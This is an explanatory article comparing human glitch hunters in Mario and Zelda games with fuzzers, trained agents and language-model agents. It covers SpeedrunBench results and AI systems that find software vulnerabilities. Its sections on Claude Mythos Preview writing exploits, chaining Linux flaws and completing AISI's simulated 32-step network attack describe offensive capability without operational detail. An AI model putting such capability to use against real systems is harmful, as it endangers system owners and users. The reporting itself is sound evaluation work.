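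This kind of competition matters less in a Mario level, where the fuzzer has only one goal. Vadayath and colleagues tested whether annotations work better one at a time by making 15 copies of the database program SQLite, each with annotations for a single fault. The results were still mixed. With the language model's annotations, the fuzzer triggered two faults it had missed before, but took longer to trigger three others. The two new faults appeared in fewer than half of the runs, so triggering them may have been luck.

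When only one fault has annotations, a delay must have a cause other than competition for effort. For a fault called SQL012, Vadayath and colleagues found that a human annotation tracked an unhelpful variable. Of the 2,995 saved inputs that reached the fault, 2,978 gave this variable the same value, so the annotation gave the fuzzer almost no way to tell which inputs were closer to triggering the fault.

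## Language-model agents on speedrunning tasks

In SpeedrunBench, language models search for fast runs themselves, whereas in the AIJon experiments a language model wrote annotations and a fuzzer did the searching. Fujinuma and colleagues, who work at the AI testing company Patronus AI and two universities, tested ten models on nine games. Each model ran as an agent inside OpenCode, a program that lets a language model write code, run it and respond to the results.

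The tasks are much shorter than most speedruns. The agent only has to finish the first level of Super Mario Bros., Super Mario Land and the open-source platform game SuperTux. It has to win the first gym badge in the role-playing game Pokémon Blue and reach turn 10 in the strategy game Civilization. The other games are two racing games, a maze called Astray, and Tuxemon, an open-source game similar to Pokémon. The score is the time taken, so agents that all reach the goal can still get different scores.

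### Screenshots and lists of inputs

The agents play in three settings. In the online setting, the agent sees the current screen and chooses the next input or a short series of inputs. This tests both how well it understands images and how well it plays.

In the two offline settings, the agent writes the whole run as a list with one input per frame, much like the file behind a tool-assisted speedrun. It starts from scratch in one setting and from a complete but slow run by a person, a script or an agent playing online in the other. On each turn, the agent submits a list, which a program replays from the start. The agent then finds out whether the run reached the goal and how many frames it took, or how far it got before failing. It normally has 200 turns.

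In the offline settings, the agent can press any button on the controller on any frame, so tricks that depend on one exact frame are possible. This removes an obstacle that Cook and colleagues described. But according to an earlier version of the paper by Fujinuma and colleagues, the agent gets no screenshots offline, so if a run fails, it has to work out why from how far the run got.

### Four times as slow as a run without glitches

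Pokémon was the main test of online play. Claude Opus 5 won the first badge in 160,021 frames, or about 44 minutes of game time. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140. Kimi K3 got stuck early, around when the player receives the Pokédex, and never won the badge.

The human record for this stretch, about 40,435 frames or 11 minutes, comes from a speedrun in a category that bans glitches. The agents therefore took four to twelve times as long as a person playing without glitches. Much of Opus 5's lost time came from two defeats that sent the player back, one in a forest and one in the gym.

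### The effect of a slow run

An agent that starts with a working run might seem to have an advantage. On SuperTux, it was a handicap. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the level online in 9,498 frames, more than five times the human record, and the other agents received this run to improve. After 200 turns, seven agents had times between 8,412 and 9,428 frames, all within 12% of where they started. Most of the agents that started with nothing finished far ahead of them:

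| Model | Frames from scratch | Frames from the slow run | Frames from the slow run, with extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,951 | 9,094 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2,087 | 8,412 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | Did not finish | 8,887 | 2,228 |

On Super Mario Land, agents also produced faster runs from scratch than when given a starting run, but the difference was smaller. The starting run was by a human player and took 6,017 frames. Opus 5 finished in 2,835 frames from scratch and 5,385 from the starting run, while GLM 5.3 took 4,113 and 5,534.

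Fujinuma and colleagues think an agent with a working run makes small changes and keeps the same route. The task format probably encourages this. If an agent cuts a wasted second near the beginning, all the later inputs come a second earlier and the enemies are in different places, so the run may well fail. With only one test per turn, an agent that makes small changes near the end will see more successes than one that rebuilds the route.

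Starting from scratch isn't always better than starting from an existing run. No agent finished the Mario Kart 64 track from scratch. In the maze game, GPT-5.6 Sol, without access to the game or its documentation, produced a route that took 2,338 frames, longer than the 1,697-frame run that agents were given in the other setting.

On the longer tasks, the agents hardly improved the runs they received. In the racing game SuperTuxKart, they started with a lap of 168 seconds and ended between 165 and 168, more than two and a half times the record. In Civilization, no agent saved a single frame in 100 turns. In Pokémon, they started with Opus 5's online run, and none improved it by more than 1%.

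This affects the benchmark's headline result, which is that even the best agent takes more than twice as long as the human record on average. If an agent never beats the run it received, the average includes that run's time, so the average partly depends on the starting runs that the researchers chose. On Pokémon, for example, every model's score is close to 395% of the record because that is how slow Opus 5 was online.

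### Thousands of tests instead of hundreds

The last column of the table comes from an experiment in which agents could use a scorer to test up to 200 candidate runs per turn before submitting one. This allows up to 40,000 tests over 200 turns, instead of 200. Four agents started from the same slow SuperTux run as before, and all ended 4.0 to 5.1 times faster than they had without the scorer.

At least some of this kind of gain comes from removing obvious failures. In the earlier version of the paper, Fujinuma and colleagues marked a point on a SuperTux graph where an agent had cut deaths in its run from 13 to two.

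The extra tests mainly helped the agents move away from the slow run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was only 71 frames faster with the scorer than from scratch without it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 29 frames slower. Kimi K3 gained more, and GLM 5.2 had not finished from scratch. Once the two DeepSeek models had a reasonable route, up to 200 times as many tests made little difference.

Fujinuma and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1,847 frames are within 7% of the human record of 26.98 seconds, and that the best runs from scratch, at 1,918 frames, took 118% of the record. These percentages don't quite fit together, because 1,918 frames would be about 111% by the first calculation. They are consistent if the first was calculated at 64 frames a second and the second at 60. At 60 frames a second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be 14% behind the record.

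The closest any agent came to a record was on the first level of Super Mario Land. GLM 5.2 took 5,643 frames without the scorer and 2,314 with it, and the second result is within 3% of the record. It tested about 220,000 runs over roughly 114 hours. The usual limit of 200 turns with 200 tests each allows only 40,000, so the agent must have had a larger budget here. The earlier version of the paper describes the number of tests as unlimited.

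An average of one test every two seconds also suggests that the model didn't think through each run. It more likely wrote a program to generate the runs, much as Super Mario 64 players set up a brute-force search for a faster route to a known star. If so, the agent's contribution was choosing what to vary, and the result is weak evidence about whether it understood the game.

Fujinuma and colleagues tested the scorer only with models that anyone can download and run. They report no scorer results for Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models in the other tests. The newest models in the benchmark date from August 2026.

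### Three frames off a run from 2003

The starting run in most of these tests was deliberately poor. To see whether an agent could also improve a good one, Fujinuma and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a full-game tool-assisted speedrun of Super Mario Bros. that took 18,834 frames. After 200 turns, the agent returned a run that was three frames (a twentieth of a second) faster.

The original run, which they call near-optimal, was an early attempt that a player called Bisqwit published in December 2003. TASVideos lists it as obsolete and notes that it "makes a number of mistakes and detours". Within a year, another player, Mana., had a run of 18,076 frames, which Bisqwit sent to the site on Mana.'s behalf (*Submission #435*, 2004). HappyLee's *Submission #2964* (2010) reduced the count to 17,868, and SMBistic's *Submission #7110* (2021) was exactly the same length.

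The 2003 run was therefore 966 frames, or about 16 seconds, longer than the times players later achieved. The frame counts may not all start and stop at the same points. Bisqwit, for example, removed a 72-frame wait from the start of Mana.'s recording to make the times comparable. But differences of that size would explain only a small part of the gap.

In every level except the last, the game rounds the completion time up to the next multiple of 21 frames, according to TASVideos' notes on another run. Finishing one of these levels five frames earlier usually saves nothing, but it saves 21 frames if it brings the time down to the previous multiple. The three-frame saving therefore probably came from the last level or from somewhere outside the levels, such as the title screen.

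In the earlier levels, players had to find larger savings, and some of these came from glitches. *Submission #1891* (klmz, 2008) describes a run that was 21 frames faster than the previous one because of a glitch at the flagpole in level 8-2. Setting up the glitch took a lot of time, and without the set-up time the run would have been 126 frames faster, or six steps of 21. An agent that makes small changes and keeps whatever shortens the run would probably reject the first part of such a set-up, because it makes the run longer.

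Fujinuma and colleagues also report that merging two strong runs of the same game saved 26 frames compared with the faster one. This doesn't require a new trick, since a merged run can beat both originals if each is faster in a different level. The saving would fit one 21-frame step in an earlier level plus five frames in the last, but the researchers don't say where it occurred.

The paper concludes that agents can improve even near-optimal runs. The three-frame result doesn't support this, because the run was far from optimal. Players had published much faster runs, with notes on some of the glitches, long before anyone trained these models. The agent had 200 turns and recovered about 0.3% of the time difference between the run and those faster ones.

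### No reported glitches

Fujinuma and colleagues give the recent discovery in Super Mario Bros. as an example of what they want agents to be able to do, but they report no glitch that an agent discovered or used, either in the main results or in the details for each game.

The clearest missed opportunity was in Mario Kart 64, where the human record uses a shortcut that skips most of the track, but every model drove without shortcuts. All the models started from a run that the researchers supplied, and agents tended to keep the route they received, so they may never have tried leaving the track. The models may well have read about the shortcut in training, but they would still have had to find the exact inputs for it without seeing the screen.

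The benchmark gives agents little reason to look for a deep glitch. A run scores only if it reaches the goal, and otherwise the benchmark tells the agent how far it got. This feedback wouldn't show that an input had changed a useful byte in memory. The short tasks also exclude many glitches. The Minus World set-up begins in level 1-2 of Super Mario Bros., after the benchmark's task has ended, and the full ACE method needs the reset button, which isn't on the controller.

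The times are also hard to interpret because the models' training data may include descriptions of famous games and their fastest routes. Fujinuma and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing Pokémon with the less well-known Tuxemon. In Tuxemon, GLM 5.3 improved the starting run by 6.9% and Grok 4.6 by 5.9%, while no model gained more than 1% in Pokémon. However, every model found at least a slightly faster run in Pokémon, and four of the ten never reached the gym in Tuxemon.

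The models' rankings in the two games had a correlation of −0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Fujinuma and colleagues write that this is consistent with popular games being in the training data. The evidence is weak because a correlation this close to zero could easily be chance with only ten models, and the Pokémon ranking depends on differences of less than 1%. The two starting runs also differed in that an agent had played one and the other followed a script.

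The earlier version of the paper drew a different conclusion from similar tests, describing the less well-known game as generally harder. In that version, Kimi K3 improved the Pokémon run by 24.4%, mainly by avoiding the defeat in the gym. In SuperTux, GLM 5.2 finished from scratch in the earlier version and failed in the later one, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did the opposite. Results for individual models evidently vary a lot from one attempt to another. The handicap from a slow starting run appears in both versions and is more reliable.

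A benchmark for discovering glitches would need different tasks. Cook and colleagues point out that rediscovering a known trick, as their random search did with the spike jump, isn't glitch hunting. To make the search find another way across the spikes, they would have to forbid the known trick, which is difficult because a player can perform it with many different timings and useless extra inputs. They suggest asking for a run faster than the known trick allows, or building an obstacle that nobody knows how to pass. SpeedrunBench sets a similar speed target by comparing agents with human records, but an agent could beat a record by moving more efficiently, without finding a glitch. For a competition, Cook and colleagues propose testing agents on an unpublished variant of a game, so that entrants couldn't replay a known run.

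## AI systems that find flaws by reading code

Of all the automated searchers, language models that look for security flaws work most like expert glitch hunters. The players who ran their own code in Super Mario Bros. made most of their progress by reading the game's program. Language models now read code to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to crash a program or take control of a computer. A model reads the code, guesses where something might go wrong, and runs the program to test the guess. If the guess was wrong, the model starts again.

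Most accounts of what these AI systems have found come from the companies that build them. Outsiders can check some of the claims, though, because the software's maintainers have confirmed and fixed a number of the flaws.

### A first find in SQLite

In October 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent built by the security team Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind, found a flaw in the database program SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) believes this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release.

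The team gave the agent a starting point. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and asked the agent to look for related problems that the changes had left unfixed. They reasoned that a program with one mistake probably has a similar one somewhere else. threecreepio reasoned similarly when he looked in the original Super Mario Bros. for the fault from The Lost Levels. The agent started with a vague hypothesis about a fault in one part of the program and eventually triggered a slightly different one.

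The flaw would look familiar to a glitch hunter. SQLite uses −1 as a special marker in a place that otherwise holds a column number, and one function treated the marker as an ordinary number. The Lost Levels has a similar ambiguity, because it uses zero for both an empty slot and a green Koopa Troopa.

Fuzzers had missed the flaw partly because one existing set-up left out the relevant part of SQLite and another used an older version without the flaw. The team then ran the fuzzer AFL on a version with the flaw for 150 processor-hours, using starting inputs that contained the necessary keywords, and it still found nothing. Code coverage gave it little guidance, as in the maze that Vadayath and colleagues describe.

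But 150 hours is a modest effort, which the 52 processor cores in the Nyx-Net experiment would finish in under three hours. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, because most of its random changes produce text that SQLite rejects. Google Project Zero thought that a fuzzer built for the particular program would probably do at least as well as the agent.

Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw in 2025 with help from Google's threat intelligence staff, who track attackers. Walker (2025) writes in *A summer of security* that only attackers had known about the flaw. Walker doesn't say how old it was or how many attempts the agent needed.

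### Flaws that lasted for decades

By early 2026, AI systems were finding many more vulnerabilities. On 27 January, the developers of OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt internet traffic, announced twelve new vulnerabilities, all found by an AI system from the company AISLE. In an account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, AISLE credits its system with finding 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 catalogue numbers. The AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, using debuggers and other standard tools.

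Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told a security conference that Claude Code had found a flaw in Linux that had gone unnoticed for 23 years. He had more or less pointed the model at the source code and asked where the vulnerabilities were, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

The most detailed report concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe three old flaws that it found:

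| Program | Age of the flaw | Search effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Several hours, covering hundreds of files | Not stated |
| FFmpeg, which most large video services rely on | 16 years | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 |

The costs cover every run on the program. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The thousand runs produced several dozen other findings, so the great majority probably added nothing new.

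People designed the procedure and gave the model one short instruction at the start, but didn't help it after that. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies then searched different files so that they wouldn't all report the same thing, starting with the highest-rated files. A final copy threw out reports that were correct but unimportant, and human experts checked the most serious ones before Anthropic sent them to the developers.

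FFmpeg had already been fuzzed heavily. MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet* repeats Anthropic's figure that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The line fails only when a counter reaches a value reserved for "nothing here", and ordinary video never brings the counter close to it. The 128-lives glitch in Super Mario Bros. similarly needs a counter to go far beyond its usual range. A fuzzer that looks for inputs that run new code probably doesn't distinguish a counter at 10 from one at 10,000. A model that reads the code can identify that the counter could reach the reserved value, then build an input to test this.

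### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Flaws differ in how useful they are to an attacker. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash the machine, and the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to use for anything more than a crash. For the FreeBSD flaw, the model also wrote a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take full control of the server.

Models that are good at finding flaws can be poor at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 flaws that it had found in Firefox, and it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181.

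Some exploits require combining several flaws. Linux hides where things are in memory, so an attacker who can change memory also needs a way to find out where to make the change. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control of a Linux machine on which it could already run programs. None of the flaws would have been much use alone, just as changing one byte in the Minus World does nothing until a power-up appears. But even after several thousand scans, the model failed to exploit any of the Linux flaws that can be triggered over a network.

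Anthropic sells the model, and when the report appeared, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so outsiders couldn't examine the rest. Anthropic's contractors checked 198 of the reports. Their severity rating matched the model's in 89% of cases and was within one level in 98%. The strongest evidence is the flaws that developers have since fixed, including the three in the table.

### Crashes as proof

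The researchers concentrated on flaws that corrupt memory, partly because a tool called AddressSanitizer can distinguish real ones from false reports. It stops a program as soon as the program uses memory it shouldn't. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them described real flaws.

In a logic flaw, the program takes no forbidden step, but the result isn't what its makers wanted, as when a login page lets in someone without a password. Fuzzers rarely find these flaws because nothing crashes. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found many by working out what the code was supposed to do and comparing this with what it did. They add that reports of logic flaws are much harder to check reliably, and they gave few details because most of the flaws were still open to attack.

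Most game glitches resemble logic flaws. In the wall jump and the invisible vine, the game carries out valid instructions on valid memory, so Address Sanitizer would report nothing. The enemy routine in The Lost Levels is closer to the flaws that security researchers usually look for, because it writes past the end of a list. Even there, the game runs normally after the first overflow. The original console has no boundaries between the game's lists, but a checking tool adapted to treat each list as separate could have reported the overflow immediately.

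### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out long series of actions. Its exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from looking around to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has around 20 machines in four sections, and the model starts without any passwords, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

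Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that it did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

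With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The earlier version had got stuck in that exercise's ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment that the exercise was meant to test.

These results show that a model can complete a long task. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had only one try at each, it would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish three times in ten. But it can retry steps, so its first tries may fail much more often than this rate implies. Each attempt at the full task could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The model was still making progress near that limit, and AISI expects it would do better with a higher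 one.

AISI stresses that the exercises are easier than attacks on real companies. The networks are small, nobody defends them, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations need active defenders, because models may soon complete every exercise that lacks them.

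The exercise's lack of defenders matters little for a comparison with glitch hunting, since nobody defends a game against the person studying it. Two other differences matter more. First, experts built the network with flaws that lead from one to the next, as AISI explains in a later report, so the model can rely on there being a complete route. threecreepio spent months on Super Mario Bros. without knowing whether a complete route existed. Second, many of the steps produce something that the model can recognise as progress, such as a password or access to another machine, whereas a player who has just filled the last spare enemy slot in the Minus World sees only a beetle walking to the right, which doesn't look like progress.

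RAND also saw one model continue an attack from the point another model had reached, which saved time and money. A TAS maker saves effort in the same way by loading someone else's save state.

### What changes when the program is a game

Security researchers usually give a model the source code. Nintendo never published the source code of its old games, but players have written readable versions of the code for Super Mario Bros. and Super Mario 64. Models can also work from finished programs. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reconstructed source code for commercial browsers and operating systems, then found flaws in those programs.

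Models can also read code from the same period as the early Mario games. Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer at Microsoft, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a utility he wrote in 1986 for the Apple II, a home computer whose processor belongs to the same family as the one in the NES. According to Slashdot's *Claude AI Finds Bugs In Microsoft CTO's 40-Year-Old Apple II Code*, the model translated the machine code into readable form and found several flaws. One of them makes the program do the wrong thing without any warning, as a glitch does in a game. But a small utility is much easier to understand as a whole than a game in which enemies, scenery and controls all affect one another.

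Chris Lewis uses Claude to decompile Snowboard Kids 2, a Nintendo 64 game from 1999. Willison describes the aim as writing source code that compiles to exactly the same program, down to the order of the instructions. A computer can check each attempt automatically and return the result to the model. There is no equally exact test for whether an odd event in a game is a useful glitch.

The other big difference is how an input reaches the faulty code. To test FFmpeg, a model can write any video file, including one that no camera would produce. In a game, every value in memory has to come from something the player does. A model that spotted the fault in Super Mario Bros. would still have to find a series of button presses that brings a Blooper to height 156 while Luigi is on the ground and Bowser appears. In many security tests, a few lines of code do the equivalent work.

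### No known glitch found by a model

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published case of a language model finding a new gameplay glitch by reading a disassembled or decompiled game. This is weak evidence about what models can do. Players often share discoveries in private chats or long forum threads, so a case could have gone largely unnoticed. There also seems to be no published account of a serious attempt that failed. Anthropic spent about $10,000 searching FFmpeg alone, and nobody is known to have spent a similar amount on an old game.

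The closest case involves networking code for games. Glenn Fiedler, who writes such code, had Claude Fable 5 check libraries that he had considered secure for ten years. GamesBeat's *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities* reports that he worked through the night to fix what it found. These were ordinary security flaws, which a player couldn't use to finish a level faster.

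In Super Mario 64, a person has already found a flaw by reading the code, which is the first half of what a model would have to do. On the TASVideos forum, Personman quotes someone who looked briefly at the game's decompiled code after finding a way to run code in another Nintendo 64 game. If the number that stores the sound setting is too large, pressing the sound button on the file selection screen makes the game write to the wrong place in memory. The person quoted could use this to switch off part of the title screen, but gave up on getting further and left the problem for other readers.

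## What human glitch hunters had that the agents lacked

The person who looked briefly at the Super Mario 64 code could read the whole program and compare it with a similar discovery in another game. Most automated players have had neither the code nor an earlier discovery to draw on. Many have also had fewer buttons, less freedom to go back and try again, and much less time than human glitch hunters. The table compares the main searches, including one for the Barrier Skip, a way past a magical barrier in The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker.

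| Search | Could see | Could press | Could save | Sign of getting closer | Time spent | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrunners, ACE in Super Mario Bros. | Screen, memory, program | Both controllers and reset | Save states, shared notes | Knowing which obstacles remained | About a year, on and off | A way to run their own code |
| Players, A Button Challenge | Screen, memory, program | Everything, but A as rarely as possible | Save states, published routes | Fewer presses of A | More than 20 years | Parallel universes and many other exploits |
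| Players, Barrier Skip | Screen, later a record of inputs | The whole controller | A shared log of discoveries | Getting partly through the barrier | About nine years | Several ways past the barrier |
| Evolution strategy, Q*bert | Small grey images | Joystick, every four frames | The best networks of each round | Final score | Ten hours on 400 processors | Almost a million points |
| Trained agents, hide-and-seek | Objects in view | Move, grab, lock | Skills already learned | Winning | About 380 million games | Box surfing |
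| Trained agents, NHL 26 | Puck, net and goalie | Sticks and buttons, every five frames | A list of known shots | Goals and smaller rewards | Up to 48 hours | Ten or more ways to score |
| Fuzzers, Super Mario Bros. | Mario's position | The game's buttons | Inputs and snapshots | A new position | Minutes to half a day per level | The wall jump |
| Language models, offline speedruns | How far each run got | Any button on any frame | Lists of inputs | Distance, then time | Usually 200 turns | Faster runs, no reported glitch |
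| Claude Mythos Preview, security flaws | The program | Any input file | Work within one run | Crashes | Hundreds of runs per program | Flaws up to 27 years old |

The speedrunners had almost every advantage at once, so their success alone doesn't show which one mattered. The automated searches are better evidence of this because different searches lacked different advantages.

### What the hunters knew

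The hunters knew enough about the console and the games' code to reject some ideas without testing them. The console can garble the controller's signal while a game plays a recorded sound. Many programmers worked around this fault by having the game read the controller until two readings matched, and one trick in Super Mario Bros. 3 exploits this repeated reading. Players wondered whether the trick would also work in the original Super Mario Bros. Because that game doesn't use recorded sounds, its programmers never added the workaround, so -7 could rule out the trick. Random inputs could not have settled the question, because even after a thousand failures the next attempt might still work.

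The hunters also built tools to investigate the game. threecreepio made a modified copy of the game for browsing each level's enemies. An early idea for shifting the enemy data with a vine glitch failed, but the hunters learned from it how many enemies the Minus World contained. 100th_Coin wanted to test all 256 values of the crucial byte, but his emulator couldn't run disk games, so he copied the memory contents from another emulator into his own.

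Glitch hunters got ideas about where to look from related games. Players had taken over Super Mario World by 2012 and Super Mario Bros. 3 by 2014, according to a list that the judge Challenger posted with the finished run. Cook and colleagues explain that glitch hunters often try what has worked in another game, because games share engines and programming methods.

But experts could also discourage a search. 100th_Coin joined the group after hearing Kosmic say on a live stream that ACE in Super Mario Bros. was extremely close but not possible. If he had believed Kosmic, the group would have lacked the person who knew how to use the graphics chip.

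By a rough estimate, 74 of the 237 glitches that Forward and colleagues sorted, or 31%, depend on something the screen doesn't show. In 47 of these, the game fails to clear an old value or to set a starting value properly. The other 27 involve full object slots, numbers that pass their limits, or reads and writes beyond the end of a list. The 107 glitches (45%) that they attribute to errors of time and state are a poorer measure, because that class includes the wall jump, which a player can find by watching Mario's feet.

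This estimate could be well off in either direction. Forward and colleagues judged causes from how the glitches look in play, without inspecting the games' memory. Their list comes from a fan wiki, so it covers only glitches that someone noticed and chose to record. Glitches with no visible effect are the least likely to appear there.

The share of time-and-state errors rose from 28% in Super Mario Bros. to 54% in Super Mario 64. Super Mario 64's reconstructed code has more than 600,000 lines, compared with about 8,000 lines of assembly for Super Mario Bros. Forward and colleagues think the extra code and state led to more of these errors. If so, an agent that sees only the screen is at a greater disadvantage in larger games.

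Seeing hidden values matters more for discovering a glitch than for performing it. Forward and colleagues reproduced all but three of the 122 glitches from the three two-dimensional games by following other people's descriptions. They couldn't reproduce the Super Mario 64 glitches, but they attribute this to a lack of skill. Once somebody has worked out the steps, a player with only a screen and a controller can usually follow them.

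### What the usual training environment rules out

Researchers who train agents on Super Mario Bros. often use gym-super-mario-bros, a free package that connects the game to their training programs. PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, the download page for one version, describes an agent that can press all 256 combinations of buttons on one controller. Researchers can also choose from three shorter lists of combinations. DI-engine's *Gym-Super-Mario-Bros*, a guide to using the package with another training tool, gives all three, which contain five, seven and twelve combinations and leave out Start and Select. The guide's sample agent has only two choices, running right and jumping right, so Mario can't stop or turn round.

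Such lists make it much easier for an agent to learn to finish a level. With the list of seven combinations, an agent can make ten successive choices in only 282 million ways, a tiny fraction of the number with all 256. But the agent can't discover anything that needs a missing combination.

Repeating each input simplifies learning too. An early version of *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym* (Kauten, 2018) held every input for four frames by default and offered a one-frame alternative. An agent using the default could start a jump on only one frame in four, so it could perform a wall jump only if Mario happened to reach the wall on the right frame.

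The agent's reward on each step is

r = v + c + d,

where v is how far Mario has moved to the right, c is a penalty when the game's clock ticks, and d is −15 if Mario dies and 0 otherwise. The package also limits r to between −15 and 15. Dying therefore costs directly only as much as 15 units of movement. The larger cost is that the episode, one attempt at the task, ends at once when the agent is training on a single level, and the agent can earn nothing more. In the version for the whole game, it has three lives.

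These rules exclude most of the ACE route from the start:

| Step in the route | Obstacle in the package |
|---|---|
| Complete the three-level Minus World | Only the disk version has it, and the package uses the cartridge game |
| Let Mario die so that Luigi gets a turn | Death costs reward, and the agent apparently has no access to the title screen, where a player selects a two-player game |
| Change one byte of the program | A cartridge's program is in read-only memory |
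| Press reset after the crash | Reset isn't one of the 256 combinations |
| Enter the final instructions | They need both controllers, and the agent has one |

The training program can restart an episode, but the agent can't choose a restart as a move. Even the first of the final instructions requires A, B, Up, Down and Left on one controller while the other controller supplies a second number. None of the three shorter lists combines Up and Down.

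A different reward wouldn't remove these obstacles. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Supermario* describes a version with five separate rewards, including ones for collecting coins and killing enemies, but each attempt still ends at death or the flagpole. An agent trained on these rewards may play in more varied ways, but it still can't press reset.

Agents have faced similar limits in other games. Speedrunners of Resident Evil 7 repeatedly change the frame rate in the settings menu during a run, and Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent that has had access to such settings. In the Pac-Man competitions of the 2010s, agents couldn't reach the broken screen near the end of the arcade game because they played a version that researchers had rewritten.

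But agents without some of these limits haven't found deep glitches either. The language models in the offline speedruns could press any button on any frame. Murphy's program could read all the working memory and go back to saved states, although it built its play from short pieces of a human player's input. A better interface makes some discoveries possible, but the searcher still has to know what is worth trying.

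### Nine years at the barrier

Time Extension explains that glitch hunters see a crash as a possible sign of a fault they can use, which is why the clip from The Lost Levels interested them. Most players would treat a crash as a nuisance. With the Barrier Skip, players had no such sign to start from, only a place they wanted to get past.

In The Wind Waker, the hero, Link, descends to a sunken castle to collect a sword. A bridge leads from there towards the end of the game, but a barrier blocks it. If Link gets behind the barrier, the game knocks him back out. Getting past the barrier would let runners skip a large part of the game.

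ZeldaSpeedRuns, a community site for Zelda speedrunners, keeps a dated log of discoveries. In June 2010, MajoraMIM got behind the first of the barrier's invisible walls. In October 2012, abahbob tested a theory that involved faking Link's death. In May 2016, dragonbane0 proposed "actor unloading" (making the game remove objects from memory), but none of these efforts got anyone across the bridge.

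In August 2016 Girtana1 posted a video of Link on the far side of the barrier. It didn't show how he had got there, and players had seen so many fakes that Girtana1 eventually took it down. Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible* reports that LinkOscuro then got through the barrier in the game's high-definition remake, using a recently discovered glitch that gives Link enormous speed. Zelda Dungeon adds that LinkOscuro captured this on the live-streaming site Twitch. Players now had good evidence that the skip was possible, but nobody could do it reliably.

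In April 2017 Girtana1, the player others had doubted, got through the barrier again while running software that recorded every controller input. The recording gave runners the information they had been missing, and they soon worked out that Link had to line up with a nearby wall and slide into the barrier at high speed, according to Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning*. Reproducing the skip in the remake therefore took about eight months, although Forward and colleagues say it took years.

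Speedrunners didn't get past the barrier in the original GameCube version until 2019, because Link can't reach the necessary speed there. On 27 June R3D found an apparently minor glitch that left an arrow stuck in Link's hand. By 2 July LegendofLinkk had turned it into a quick way to create large numbers of arrows, and on 5 July dragonbane0 used them to get past the barrier. Kotaku Australia explains that the player fires arrows inside the castle until the game starts removing other objects to make room. The arrows remain when Link goes outside, so the barrier isn't there.

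This is probably the idea that dragonbane0 had proposed three years earlier. Players had no easy way to fill the memory until another player found one by a different route, and the skip followed within days. By the end of that month, the fastest run had fallen from 3 hours 48 minutes to 1 hour 15 minutes, partly because players found other uses for the same method.

The hunters had incentives to find the skip. Kotaku reports a bounty of at least $800, and the hunters could reason that getting past the barrier might save a lot of time, although the first method in the remake promised only about five minutes. Understanding what the skip would be worth let people pursue it through years of failures, from which an agent rewarded for each step of progress would have learned nothing.

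People also remember discoveries that have no use yet. In 2018 HappyLee found a way for Mario to slip into a wall in the last level of The Lost Levels. It saved no time, so he had no practical use for it until the ACE run of 2026, according to the notes by HappyLee and colleagues. An agent trained only on speed would have received no reward for repeating the trick, and would have had no record of it eight years later.

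This shared memory is unreliable, though. FIERCELINKMASTER described a Wind Waker glitch called Zombie Hovering in a forum post in 2007, and nobody noticed. Cerpin rediscovered it almost three years later, and within days players were using it to skip several parts of the game. A fuzzer would have kept the first discovery in its archive, but only if it had classified the glitch as new.

### Decades of play and hours of training

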